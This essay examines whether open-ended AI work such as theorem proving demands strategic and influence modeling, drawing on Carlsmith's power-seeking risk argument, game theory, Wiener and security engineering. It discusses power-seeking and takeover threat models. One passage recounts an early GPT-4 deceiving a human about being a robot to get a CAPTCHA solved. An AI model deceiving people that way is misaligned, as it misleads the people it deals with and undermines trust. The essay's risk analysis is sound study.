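# Competitive and Cooperative Open-Ended Tasks: How Much Strategic Modeling Each Requires

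## The question and the argument it belongs to

An open-ended task is one whose steps and acceptable solutions nobody has listed in advance, so whoever does it must choose subgoals and adapt plans over a long period. Proving a mathematical conjecture and running an election campaign are both open-ended tasks, but the campaign requires much more knowledge of other people. That difference matters in the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), where one influential argument holds that systems good enough to do the most valuable work will probably also understand what they could gain from power over people.

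A mathematician looking for a proof needs definitions, earlier theorems and a feel for which techniques work on which problems. She tries a lemma, finds a counterexample, weakens the lemma and tries again. The conjecture does not get harder because she is getting close. Referees, her employer and a rival group that might publish first all matter to her career, but misjudging what they want would not make her proof any less valid.

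A campaign manager mostly needs to understand people. The manager must guess what would bring undecided voters to the polls. If the candidate softens a position on taxes, the other side will attack the change, newspapers will report the attack, and part of the candidate's own party may stay at home. Meanwhile, the opposing manager is making the same sort of guesses from the other side. Even the result of the job is a change in what other people do on election day.

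The question is whether this contrast is accurate and, if so, whether anyone could build an AI that does the mathematician's kind of work without the manager's kind of knowledge.

### Modeling other agents

Strategic modeling means representing other agents as having aims and responding to what one does, and using that representation to choose actions. For example, a shopkeeper might decide against a price cut because the shop across the street would match it. Influence modeling is the part of strategic modeling that represents one's own means of changing what others believe, want or can do. A canvasser does it when she works out which argument will persuade a particular household.

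The rest of the vocabulary comes from game theory. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) separates games of strategy from games of skill and games of chance. In a game of strategy, each player's best action depends on what the other players do. Schelling, an economist, sorted these games into three kinds by how far the players' interests agree, and illustrated all three with one story. Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station.

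- In a zero-sum task, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Moriarty wins the prize if both men get off at the same station, and Holmes wins it if they do not.
- In a common-interest task, all the agents gain or lose together. Both men win if they get off at the same station, and neither cares which.
- In a mixed-motive task, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both men gain by meeting, but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another.

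Chess is a zero-sum game, charades is a common-interest game, and a wage negotiation has mixed motives. Schelling insisted that common-interest games are fully games of strategy, since Holmes still has to guess what Moriarty expects him to do even when they want the same outcome. A task can therefore be cooperative and still require a model of someone else. The mathematician working at her desk isn't playing a game of strategy, so the contrast between the proof and the campaign is not one between cooperation and competition.

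Pure conflict is also rarer than the word "competitive" suggests. Almost all decision problems with several people mix common and conflicting interests, according to the Nobel Prize (2005) committee's background paper on Schelling's work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) considers games in which two players have two options each. Counting only differences in how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, some pair will usually have a reason to team up. This count covers possible payoff tables, not jobs, and the paper states only as a belief that the real world looks similar. Still, business rivals seldom have completely opposed interests. Two firms that compete for customers may both want the same tariff repealed.

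Open-endedness also comes in degrees, and AI evaluators have tried to measure something close to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, rates most of its test tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", the features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out, such as vague instructions or unclear criteria for success. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. None of the tasks required the AI to cooperate or compete with anyone. Rapid progress on that test is therefore progress on fairly tidy work of the mathematician's kind, and it tells us little about how well AI would handle campaigns.

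### Carlsmith's definitions

The question matters because of an argument about risk, stated most carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report by a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises: by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems of a certain type; there will be strong incentives to build them; making them safe will be much harder than making them merely attractive to use; some will seek power in unintended and very damaging ways; this will scale up until humanity has permanently lost control; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

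The type of system has three defining properties.

Carlsmith calls a system APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) if it has three properties. It has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. It does *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models are broad and accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

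He offers a rough test for strategic awareness. The system must be able to describe, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, fails the test. It plans against an opponent, but it models only the game. A system can therefore be superhuman at a zero-sum game without any strategic awareness, because anticipating an opponent's moves doesn't require understanding what control over people would make possible.

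Carlsmith's list of power-granting tasks mixes scientific research and engineering with business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. A system has to excel at only some set of these to count as advanced. Strategic awareness follows easily from capability at the strategic tasks. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, and it is hard to see how it could be that good otherwise. No equally quick argument works for research and engineering. A machine that designs better batteries than any human has advanced capability by Carlsmith's definition, but that doesn't settle whether it must also have strategic awareness. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, likewise lists capability, goal-directedness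 and situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its situation) as separate preconditions of the danger.

### Three reasons to expect such systems, and a caution

The question belongs to the second of the six premises, which is about incentives. Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate advanced capabilities and asks whether they will have to build APS systems to do it. He starts with reasons for doubt. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level machines had reached by 2021. Specialists in an economy often don't need to understand the whole economy. And if APS systems are dangerous, people have a reason to invest in something else.

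Against these he sets three reasons to expect APS systems anyway.

The first is usefulness. Selling a product, running a good series of experiments or winning a war all involve choosing actions by their likely results in a complex, unfamiliar setting with little room for trial and error. Strategic awareness helps a system understand its situation, deal with other agents and see the available ways to reach its objective. Anyone who wants an AI to pursue business, military or political aims will want it to understand how power is gained and used.

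The second reason is that, with the techniques available, building an APS system may be the most efficient way to do a task even if the task does not require one. Carlsmith compares this to a world in which people want tables and the only affordable wood is flammable. People will have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, developers who lack training data for most useful tasks may do best to train one system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task. If they give it that picture by training it on huge amounts of internet text, they will find it hard to keep it from learning about its strategic situation.

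The third reason is that planning and awareness may arise as byproducts of sophistication. A system heavily optimized for a task as harmless as predicting text might learn to plan internally, and a system with access to one body of information might infer strategically important facts that its designers never thought it could learn.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, but he hedges it. He thinks claims of the form "humans do this task using that capability, so an AI will need the capability too" have quite a poor record. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that played the video game StarCraft or wrote complex code planned at all, though one might have expected those tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars likewise had little of the big-picture understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected driving to require. If APS systems turned out not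 to be uniquely useful for the work people want done, he writes, that would be "a substantial source of comfort."

Carlsmith's position has changed little since. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he expects AI development to lead by default to planning agents with enough awareness to be dangerous. But he also thinks people could probably get a large amount of useful mental work from systems that lack such awareness, do not plan coherently, or have only short-term goals.

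### The reassuring argument

Carlsmith's remark about comfort suggests an argument in the opposite direction. The reconstruction below separates the premises to show what each critic rejects.

1. Some open-ended tasks can be done at an advanced level with little strategic modeling.
2. A system can be built that does those tasks and lacks the rest.
3. Such tasks make up much of what people will pay for.

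Therefore, demand for advanced AI need not be demand for strategically aware AI.

The argument has a gap because its first premise is about modeling other agents, while its conclusion is about strategic awareness, which also covers power over the physical environment. A theorem-prover that knew nothing about people might still work out that more computing power would speed up its search, and so pass half of Carlsmith's test. But it could not see that people control the computers, or work out how to get around those people. The argument's reassurance is that a system missing this second half would be a much less formidable adversary.

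If the confined system in premise 2 is possible but costs ten times as much as an APS system, buyers who want only proofs will still end up with APS systems, as in Carlsmith's example of flammable tables.

In September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers with very different views of how hard it will be to make AI safe, had a written debate that bears on the first two premises. Ngo thought that an AI trained to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was plausible, though not certain, for formal proofs, but he considered science a harder case. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires modeling it, and usually has to design experiments, which requires planning for particular consequences. People must also be able to follow and judge the results. This is a weaker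 objection to premise 1 than it looks, because the first two points make science more like agentic planning but not more like a campaign, and only the last concerns other agents.

Yudkowsky objects more strongly to premise 2. He said it is very hard to build a system that can drive red cars but would need more than a few small changes to drive blue ones, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. If proving theorems, doing science and manipulating people draw on the same deep patterns of problem-solving, then training a system to prove theorems also gives it most of the ability to manipulate people. Ngo replied that a system can have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world, depending on what it trained on. Neither could point to a system that settled the matter. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) agrees with Yudkowsky on planning. One of its section headings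 is "Being capable of hard tasks implies approximate consequentialism", where consequentialism means choosing actions for the sake of future outcomes. If that is right, a system that can do hard science can also do agentic planning, though strategic awareness would still take a further step.

Another way to deny premise 2 starts from how developers train their systems. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider one large model that learns first from general data and then from human ratings of its work on a wide range of computer tasks. Such a model scores better if it knows how people will respond to its behavior, and especially what its supervisors are looking for. The paper cites an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4, which reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot and then told a human that it needed help with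 an online "prove you are human" puzzle because of poor eyesight. This is a small example of influence modeling by a system that nobody had built to run campaigns. Ngo's position in the paper is compatible with his position in the debate, because the paper is about a model trained on nearly everything and the debate was about one trained on proofs. Proposals to keep models of humans out of AI altogether amount to a bet that the second kind of training can be made worthwhile.

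Carlsmith's argument from usefulness threatens premise 3 most directly, because a buyer who wants to win a market or an election will not settle for a theorem-prover. Yudkowsky similarly remarked in passing that profitable tasks seemed to him much more problematic than proofs. Neither offered figures on what people pay for. A critic who fully grants the first two premises can still reject the conclusion by denying premise 3, since an AI confined to mathematics and bridge design may be feasible but leave most of the demand unmet.

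## Indifferent nature and deliberate opponents

The first premise of the reassuring argument is that some open-ended tasks need little strategic modeling. The most likely candidates are tasks against nature, in which the obstacles don't choose their behavior in response to whoever is doing the work. Proving a conjecture is such a task, but running a campaign isn't, because a rival campaign manager can respond to each move. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought that working against nature and working against an opponent call for opposite habits of mind.

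### Wiener's two devils

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) describes the scientist as playing a game against disorganization and asks what sort of devil this opponent is. He takes two answers from an old dispute in theology. The Manichaeans saw good and evil as opposing armies, while Augustine saw evil as only the absence of good.

A Manichaean devil is an opponent who is trying to win. He bluffs, hides his methods, and changes them if we show signs of working them out. The Augustinian devil is only disorder and our own ignorance of it. It may be extremely hard to understand, but it doesn't change in response to what we learn, so our understanding of it remains valid.

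In the book's last chapter, on language and jamming, Wiener applies this to sending a message. A speaker and a listener work together against confusion, whether it comes from ordinary noise or from someone trying to jam them. A radio operator can keep using a frequency that has little static, but she can use one that the jammer has neglected only until he notices, so both sides have reason to bluff.

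Wiener says the research scientist faces the Augustinian devil, and quotes Einstein: "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean." A physicist can take her time over experiments because nature's laws will not change in response to her methods. Her best days make her career, and her bad days do it little harm. A chess player who makes one mistake loses to an alert opponent, so his worst moments matter more than his best. Wiener uses himself as an example. He did good work in science but kept ruining his chess games through carelessness, and he admits that this may have prejudiced him.

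Wiener argued that scientists should not guard against a malicious nature, even as a precaution, because they would waste effort on tricks that nobody is playing. A scientist who thought like a police detective would spend most of her time on suspects who would have answered a direct question. For the same reason, he considered a soldier's training a handicap in science, and he blamed the detective-mindedness of research administrators for much of the barren science of his day. But he also recognized that scientists' trust tends to make them the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics.

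If he was right, skill against nature and skill against people can occur separately, at least in humans, as the first premise requires. But his evidence is thin. It consists of his own chess and his impressions of colleagues, and it concerns habits more than abilities. A physicist who expects no tricks in the laboratory may still be able to learn poker.

Wiener had worked on both kinds of problem. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison, traces his thinking about enemies to the Second World War. In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, Wiener volunteered for war research and set out to build a device that would tell anti-aircraft gunners where to aim. A shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a plane, and by then a weaving pilot would be somewhere else. Wiener's machine used the radar track of an individual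 plane to calculate the statistics of its motion over the last several tens of seconds, then predicted its next position from those statistics. The calculation was the same whether a swerve came from the pilot, a fault in the plane or a gust of wind. The predictions astonished the officials who saw them, but they were accurate only a couple of seconds ahead. Wiener's sponsors did not renew his contract because they judged the work too impractical, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*.

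The same opponent can be predictable within one encounter and adapt over a series of them. The pilot was a deliberate enemy, but the machine predicted his path statistically, as if he were weather, and over two seconds that worked. It might not have worked over a longer campaign. Pilots who learned how the guns aimed could have flown steadily for half a minute and then turned sharply, and gunners relying on the statistics would have aimed at the wrong place.

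### Accidents and attackers

Engineers draw the same distinction when they ask what a system has to survive. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, contrast an imaginary "Murphy's computer", named after Murphy's law, which suffers from ordinary bugs and breakdowns, with "Satan's computer", which deliberately gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes random faults from an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make things fail.

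One of Britain's largest banks built a system that could cope with Murphy's computer. The bank wanted customers to be able to withdraw some cash at night, while its central computers were busy with other work, so it encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip. The cash machines had a copy of the key and could check the PIN without contacting the bank. Honest customers typed the right PIN and got their money.

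Then a criminal with a card-encoding machine discovered that nothing tied the PIN to the account number. He could write someone else's account number on his own card, type his own PIN and empty the other person's account. He taught the trick to others. At least two criminal trials followed, and the bad publicity forced the bank to check every withdrawal online.

Random damage to a card would hardly ever have exposed this flaw, since a scrambled strip is unlikely to contain another customer's valid account number. Years of normal use would have made the design look sound, but that record was evidence only about customers who were not looking for a way in. In contrast, a bridge's survival through many winters is good evidence about the next one, because the weather does not depend on where the bridge is weak.

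Specialists miss such flaws too. Anderson and Needham study cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that computers use to check whom they are dealing with. Experts overlooked a serious error in one published protocol for 12 years and in another for 17. Needham himself had published the second with a colleague in 1978. An attacker could exploit its error by relaying messages between two users so that one of them mistook him for the other. Anderson and Needham compare this attack to a trick pointed out by the mathematician John Conway. Someone with no talent for chess can play two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other, and relay their moves. Putting the users' names into the messages fixed the protocol.

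None of this required a detailed model of the criminal. In analyzing protocols, Anderson and Needham assume that the attacker controls the network and can alter any message. His motives and temperament hardly matter to the analysis, but nobody can be sure of having thought of everything he can do. Schneier says that a security engineer has to imagine an adversary inside the system who is constantly looking for new ways to subvert it. Defending a system is therefore an open-ended task even when the defender knows almost nothing about its attackers.

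### A convoy on two roads

A thinking opponent changes the right plan, as a small calculation shows. A convoy must reach a town by a north road or a longer south road. Taking the south road adds 4 to the convoy's total loss, and a hit on either road adds 10.

Suppose first that the only danger is storms, which hit the north road with probability 0.3 and never reach the south. The average loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 going north and 4 going south, so the convoy should go north every time. It can keep doing so for years because its choices don't affect the weather.

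Now suppose there are no storms but an ambusher, who picks one road each day without seeing which way the convoy sets off. The convoy's losses are:

| | Ambusher waits in the north | Ambusher waits in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy goes north | 10 | 0 |
| Convoy goes south | 4 | 14 |

If the convoy always goes north, it loses 10 on every trip once the ambusher has noticed. If it always goes south, it loses 14. If it strictly alternates, an ambusher who spots the pattern will be waiting on the right road every day, and the convoy will lose 12 on average.

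The convoy does better by being unpredictable. Suppose it uses a random device to go north with probability *p*. Its expected loss is 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 6*p*, if the ambusher waits in the north, and 14(1 − *p*), or 14 − 14*p*, if he waits in the south. Raising *p* lowers the expected loss from a southern ambush and raises the loss from a northern one, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. At *p* = 1/2, both are 7. The convoy can therefore hold its expected loss to 7 by tossing a coin each morning, even if the ambusher knows about the coin.

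The ambusher can make the same calculation from his side. If he waits in the north with probability *q*, a convoy going north loses 10*q* on average and a convoy going south loses 14 − 10*q*. Both losses are again 7 when *q* = 0.7, so his safe mix is to wait in the north 70% of the time. Against a convoy that tosses a coin, he does equally well on either road, but any mix other than 70% would let a convoy exploit him. If he waited in the north only half the time, the convoy could go north every day and lose just 5 on average.

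The two calculations agree because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlor Games," 1928). The theorem shows that every zero-sum game in which two players each have a finite number of options has a value, here 7. One player can mix options at random so that their expected loss is at most this value, whatever the other player does. The other player can mix options so that this expected loss is at least the same value, whatever the first player does.

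Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, recalls that the French mathematician Émile Borel had already seen the importance of random mixing but doubted that the two guarantees always meet. Without mixing, they often don't. In Forgó's example of a penalty kick, which uses invented but plausible numbers, a kicker who always chooses the same side is guaranteed only 5 goals in 10, while a goalkeeper who always chooses the same place is guaranteed only to concede no more than 8. If both choose each side about 42% of the time and the middle about 17%, the two guarantees meet at roughly 7.2 goals. Small Wars Journal describes a system, developed with researchers at the University of Southern California, that used game theory to randomize police patrols against fare evasion on Los Angeles public transit.

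The convoy's commander needs to know only the ambusher's options and the payoffs. Because the game is zero-sum, his gains are her losses, and she can write the whole payoff table without knowing anything about his character. If she flips the coin, she loses 7 on average wherever he waits, even if she has misjudged what he wants. A program that learns a zero-sum game by playing against copies of itself likewise does not need to study human players.

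Understanding the ambusher's psychology could still reduce her losses. If she learned that he disliked the northern cold and waited there only 40% of the time, she could go north every day and lose 4 instead of 7. But she would then be predictable, and he could exploit that as soon as he noticed.

The convoy example also helps with a disagreement about whether to imagine a malicious opponent. Anderson and Needham suggest that engineers who build ordinary fault-tolerant systems may learn something by imagining a thoroughly wicked computer, whereas Wiener thought that such imaginings waste a scientist's effort. If storms are the only danger, the convoy's loss per trip is 3.5 when the commander tosses a coin and 3 when she always goes north. If there is a watchful ambusher, the loss is 7 with the coin and 10 when she always goes north. A commander who doesn't know which danger she faces should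 toss the coin if she thinks the chance of an ambusher is above one in seven. Wiener's advice holds for a physicist because the chance that nature is plotting against her is practically zero, but someone designing cash machines can be almost certain that a thief will turn up.

The theorem holds only if the table is complete. If the ambusher bribes a clerk to tell him each morning how the coin fell, he will be on the right road every day, and the convoy's average loss will rise from 7 to 12. The bank's designers likewise failed to consider that a customer might rewrite the card. The rules of a board game list the possible moves, but in most real conflicts, including attacks on military supply lines, much of the work is finding out what the moves are.

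### Obstacles that adapt

Some obstacles fit neither of Wiener's devils neatly. Wiener himself noticed, for example, that just when doctors seem to have conquered a germ, it may mutate and show traits that look designed to send medicine back to the start.

Drug resistance arises through natural selection, even though it can look designed. A drug kills the germs that are susceptible to it, and the few that happen to resist it multiply. Germs have no model of the doctor, so they cannot bluff or hold a resistant strain in reserve until every hospital has committed itself to one drug. But unlike a storm, they adapt to what people do, so using a treatment now changes how well it will work next year. Doctors therefore plan for the adaptation, for example by giving several drugs at once so that a germ that resists one of them dies from another. This planning requires a good understanding of natural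 selection, but no reasoning about an opponent's intentions.

Crop pests adapt in the same way, and farmers can use tactics against them that would fail against a person. Some farmers who plant a crop that makes its own insecticide leave part of the land to ordinary plants. Susceptible insects survive there and breed with the resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance. Farmers can announce this plan publicly without weakening it, because the insects can't learn of it. A fixed crop rotation can also work for a long time, because insects need many generations to evolve around it, whereas the convoy that alternated roads lost 12 a trip as soon as the ambusher saw the pattern.

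A market can present either kind of obstacle, depending on whether other traders are watching for a buyer's pattern. When a pension fund buys a large block of shares, it uses up the cheapest offers and the price rises. The fund can treat this effect much as an engineer treats a beam that bends under load. It can measure how far the price moves for a given order, then split the purchase into pieces small enough to keep the cost down. The fund has to allow for its own effect on the price, but it doesn't need to model what any particular seller is thinking. If other traders detect the pattern and start buying ahead of the fund to sell to it at a higher price, the fund faces deliberate opponents, as the convoy did. It then has reason to vary the size and timing of its orders so that those traders cannot recognize them.

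Fraudulent research data are harder to classify. The scientist who relies on them is working on a task against nature, and the protein or star she studies does not try to deceive her. But some of her evidence comes from other people, and a colleague who invents results chooses them to convince readers like her. If journals begin to check for suspiciously tidy numbers, the next forger can add some noise. Wiener's advice to trust nature is sound in the laboratory, but it is dangerous to apply it to other people's papers. Reading them requires at least some of the detective's suspicion that Wiener wanted to keep out of science.

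How much strategic modeling a task needs therefore depends mainly on whether the obstacle adapts, and how cleverly, and little on whether it is alive or consists of people. A planner facing thousands of human traders may need only a price curve. Statistics are enough for an obstacle that does not adapt, and an understanding of selection may be enough for one that adapts blindly. The planner has to treat an opponent as an agent with aims only if it can foresee a plan and prepare for it. Even then, as the convoy example shows, the planner can sometimes work from a list of the opponent's options and payoffs without knowing how it thinks.

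## Degrees of modeling other agents

Tasks differ in how much strategic modeling they need. A manager who orders strawberries for a chain of grocery shops can think about other people in at least four ways, and her job may call for any of them.

At level 0, the manager works out how many crates fit in the cold room and how fast the fruit spoils there, without considering other people.

At level 1, an agent treats other people as a statistical pattern. Suppose a vendor pays $10 for a crate that sells for $30 and is worthless the next day. One more crate gains her $20 if it sells and loses her $10 if it doesn't, so she should keep adding crates until the chance of selling the last one falls to one in three. She estimates that chance from past sales, the weather and the calendar. Her sales depend on the choices of thousands of shoppers, but she doesn't need to model any of them individually.

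At level 2, other people pursue goals and respond to what she does. The grower likes to send full trucks, so he gives a discount on large orders. If she doubles her order before every heat wave, he will start charging more before heat waves. She has to predict his response to know what an order will cost.

At level 3, other people also model her. The grower phones to say that frost has ruined half the crop and another buyer is asking for the rest. This may be true, but he knows that she dreads empty shelves, and a grower with a full barn might make the same call. She now has to think about what he expects her to believe.

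These levels describe how the manager models a grower, and she can model the same grower at any of them. At an auction with hundreds of growers, for example, the manager might need only a price forecast. A task's classification depends on the lowest level at which someone can do it well.

### Influence as a separate dimension

The scale leaves out whether the manager considers ways to gain power over the grower. She might see that if her shops bought 80% of his crop, he would depend on her business and she could dictate terms. This is influence modeling, and she can do much of it with a simple model of him. She needs to know that he wants a steady income and has few other buyers, which is level 2, and he doesn't have to be thinking about her at all.

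Another manager may be excellent at level 3 and do very little of this. She can tell when the grower is bluffing about a frost, and she knows which of her doubts he has already allowed for. But head office has chosen the supplier and fixed the contract, so she uses her insight only to decide how many crates to take, and her model of the grower doesn't cover how to make him dependent on her.

The two dimensions are still related, because someone who understands what the grower expects her to believe nearly knows how to deceive him.

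Carlsmith's concept of strategic awareness includes knowing what power over people would bring, so it requires the second dimension. The manager who detects every bluff may lack that knowledge, while the one who plans to buy 80% of the crop has some of it. A task's level on the scale is therefore a poor guide to whether a system that does the task would be strategically aware.

A firm could even gain power over growers without any influence modeling. Suppose its purchasing software finds that growers who sell most of their crop to one buyer accept lower prices, and so concentrates its orders on them. The software represents the growers only as numbers, with no aims, but they end up just as dependent. It would lack strategic awareness, since it doesn't represent its own power or the possibility of losing it.

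### How many steps people take

Level 3 has no obvious upper limit. The manager can model the grower, who models her, who models him, and so on. Economists use a guessing game to study how many of these steps people take. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins the prize.

A player who thinks the others will choose at random expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of that, about 33. A player who expects everyone else to reason that way guesses 22. One who expects the others to guess 22 guesses 15, and the next step gives 10. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to a guess of 0. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only equilibrium, the only set of guesses from which no player could gain by changing only their own guess.

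Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this version in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of 20 German marks a round. The average first guess was about 37, and nobody chose 0. The best guess was about 25, so a player who reasoned all the way to equilibrium would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps. Nagel also ran the game with one half and with four thirds in place of two thirds. With one half and two thirds, almost half of the first guesses were close to what one or two steps would give. In each of the three versions, only 6% to 10% of first guesses were at the third step or beyond.

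Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each. In the two-thirds version, the groups' median guesses fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the last. Nagel found little sign that this came from deeper reasoning. The most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. A simpler rule fitted about three quarters of the adjustments. People whose last guess had been too high, relative to the average they started from, cut further the next time, and people who had guessed too low cut less. They approached the equilibrium mostly by learning from results, as the strawberry manager does at level 1.

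The game requires almost no influence modeling. In a group of 16, a player who changes her guess by 16 moves the average by 1. If she expects the others to average 50, accounting for her own effect lowers her best guess only from 33.3 to 32.6, and Nagel saw no indication that anyone made this correction. But in the four-thirds version, where the guesses climbed toward 100, some players chose lower numbers and said they were trying to bring the average back down. One guess of 0 instead of 100 lowers the average of 17 players by only about 6. This was hopeless as a way to win that round, though it might have changed what the others guessed in the next.

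In Nagel's step model, a player who takes two steps believes that everybody else takes exactly one. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that each player expects a mixture of people who take fewer steps than he does. They describe the population by its average number of steps. If that average is 1.5, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33, so he expects an average of 40 and guesses 27, instead of the 22 he would guess in Nagel's model. Averages between 1 and 2 steps account for results from nearly 100 games of many kinds. With an average of 1.5, the model implies that about one person in five takes three steps or more.

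Average guesses in the guessing game differed considerably between groups. The average was 38 among 20 chief executives, 37 among 33 eighty-year-olds and 32.5 among 52 American high-school students. Portfolio managers averaged 24 and game theorists 19. The model's best fit gives the executives one step of reasoning and the game theorists nearly four. The samples are small and the game is artificial, and an executive may well think further ahead about a competitor she has watched for ten years. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that running a company, which seems to belong at level 3, requires a general habit of reasoning deeply about other minds. Depth also depends on the stakes. In one variant, raising them from $1 to $4 per person roughly doubled the estimated number of steps.

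Shallow reasoning can produce a well-coordinated market. In another experiment that Camerer and colleagues analyze, 12 players decide at the same moment whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Entering pays more than staying out if there is room and less if there isn't. The players cannot talk, yet the number who enter follows the room available quite closely, even without practice. Daniel Kahneman wrote of an early version that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." In the model, this happens because some players enter more or less at random, while others think one or two steps further and fill the gaps they expect.

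A task can have an opponent and still require no modeling of that opponent. Suppose two players each guess a number, and the guess closer to two thirds of their average wins. The lower guess is always closer, so a guess of 0 can never lose. A player can work this out by arithmetic, without predicting her opponent's guess. Many people don't see this, however. In one sample of 24 students at Pasadena City College, the average guess was 54.

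### How planning gets harder with partners and opponents

Computer scientists have also studied how quickly the work of planning grows when a problem contains other agents. Their idealized planner acts for a limited number of steps in a world with finitely many states. Each action changes the state with known probabilities and earns a known reward. The planner may see only clues about the state. The question is whether some plan achieves at least a given average reward.

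*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues) proves the result for cooperating agents, and *Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk) proves the one for competing teams. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis settled the two single-agent cases in 1987.

| Who is planning | The problem is complete for |
|---|---|
| One agent who sees the full state | P |
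| One agent with partial information | PSPACE |
| Two or more cooperating agents, each with private information | NEXP |
| Two competing teams, each with at least two agents | NEXP with an NP oracle |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
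- PSPACE puts the same kind of limit on memory instead of time, so the computer may run for exponentially long as long as it keeps reusing its memory.
- NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time. The solution itself may be exponentially long, and finding it may take longer still.
- NP is the small-scale counterpart of NEXP, in which solutions are short and quick to check. An NP oracle is an imaginary helper that answers any question of this type in a single step. In the last row of the table, the machine that checks solutions can consult such a helper, even about exponentially long questions.

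The jump in difficulty from one agent to two comes from the size of a plan, which must say what to do after every possible sequence of clues. If a manager gets one of two sales reports each day, there are about a million possible histories after 20 days. A single planner never has to hold the whole plan in mind. She can work out the best action for one history at a time, reusing the same scratch paper, because the best action after a good week does not depend on what she would have done after a bad one.

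Suppose two managers draw on one warehouse, share one bonus and cannot talk during the season. The northern manager's best order depends on what her southern colleague orders, and his order depends on what he has seen, which she can only guess. Changing one line of his plan may change her best action after many different histories, and each of those changes may affect his plan again. They therefore can't fill in the plans one line at a time, and no known general method avoids treating both plans, which are enormous tables, as a whole.

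The proof by Bernstein and colleagues demonstrates this difficulty using a puzzle about covering a huge square grid with tiles when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Two partners are each given one randomly chosen square and must name its tile. If their squares are the same, their tiles must match, and if the squares are adjacent, the tiles must be allowed next to each other. Neither partner knows the other's square, so they can be sure of passing only if they have agreed in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. Finding a good plan for the partners is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that if either partner knew both squares, the partners could give consistent answers without a correct tiling, and the proof would fail.

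Competition adds another step. Goldsmith and Mundhenk ask whether one team has plans that give each of its members a positive average reward whatever the other team does. For teams of *k* agents, with plans π, the condition is:

∃ π₁, …, πₖ ∀ πₖ₊₁, …, π₂ₖ: agents 1 to *k* all have a positive average reward.

In the competitive problem, the first team must have plans that come out ahead against every reply by the second team. The cooperative problem requires only that a suitable plan exist, so someone given a plan can check it by calculating its average reward. Checking a competitive plan also requires showing that no reply defeats it. With 20 days and two possible orders a day, even one opponent has about 2 to the power of a million possible plans. Once the first team's plans are written out in full, a reply that defeats them is easy to recognize relative to the length of that text. Whether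 such a reply exists is therefore an NP question, which the oracle can answer. In the grid puzzle, the first team now needs a correct tiling whose last row cannot be the first row of any correct tiling, and the second team tries to continue from that row.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk's definition of success is strict, because the second team may sacrifice its own reward just to hurt the first. Allen considers a milder contest, in which the first team has to do well only against replies that also leave the second team with a positive reward. This problem is complete for the same class, regardless of team size. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proof requires at least two agents on each team, and they left the one-against-one case open.

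### What the ladder does and does not establish

These are all worst-case results, so they show that some planning problems of each kind are extremely hard, but not that typical ones are. They also concern finding the best possible plan, while a shop manager is usually content with a good one.

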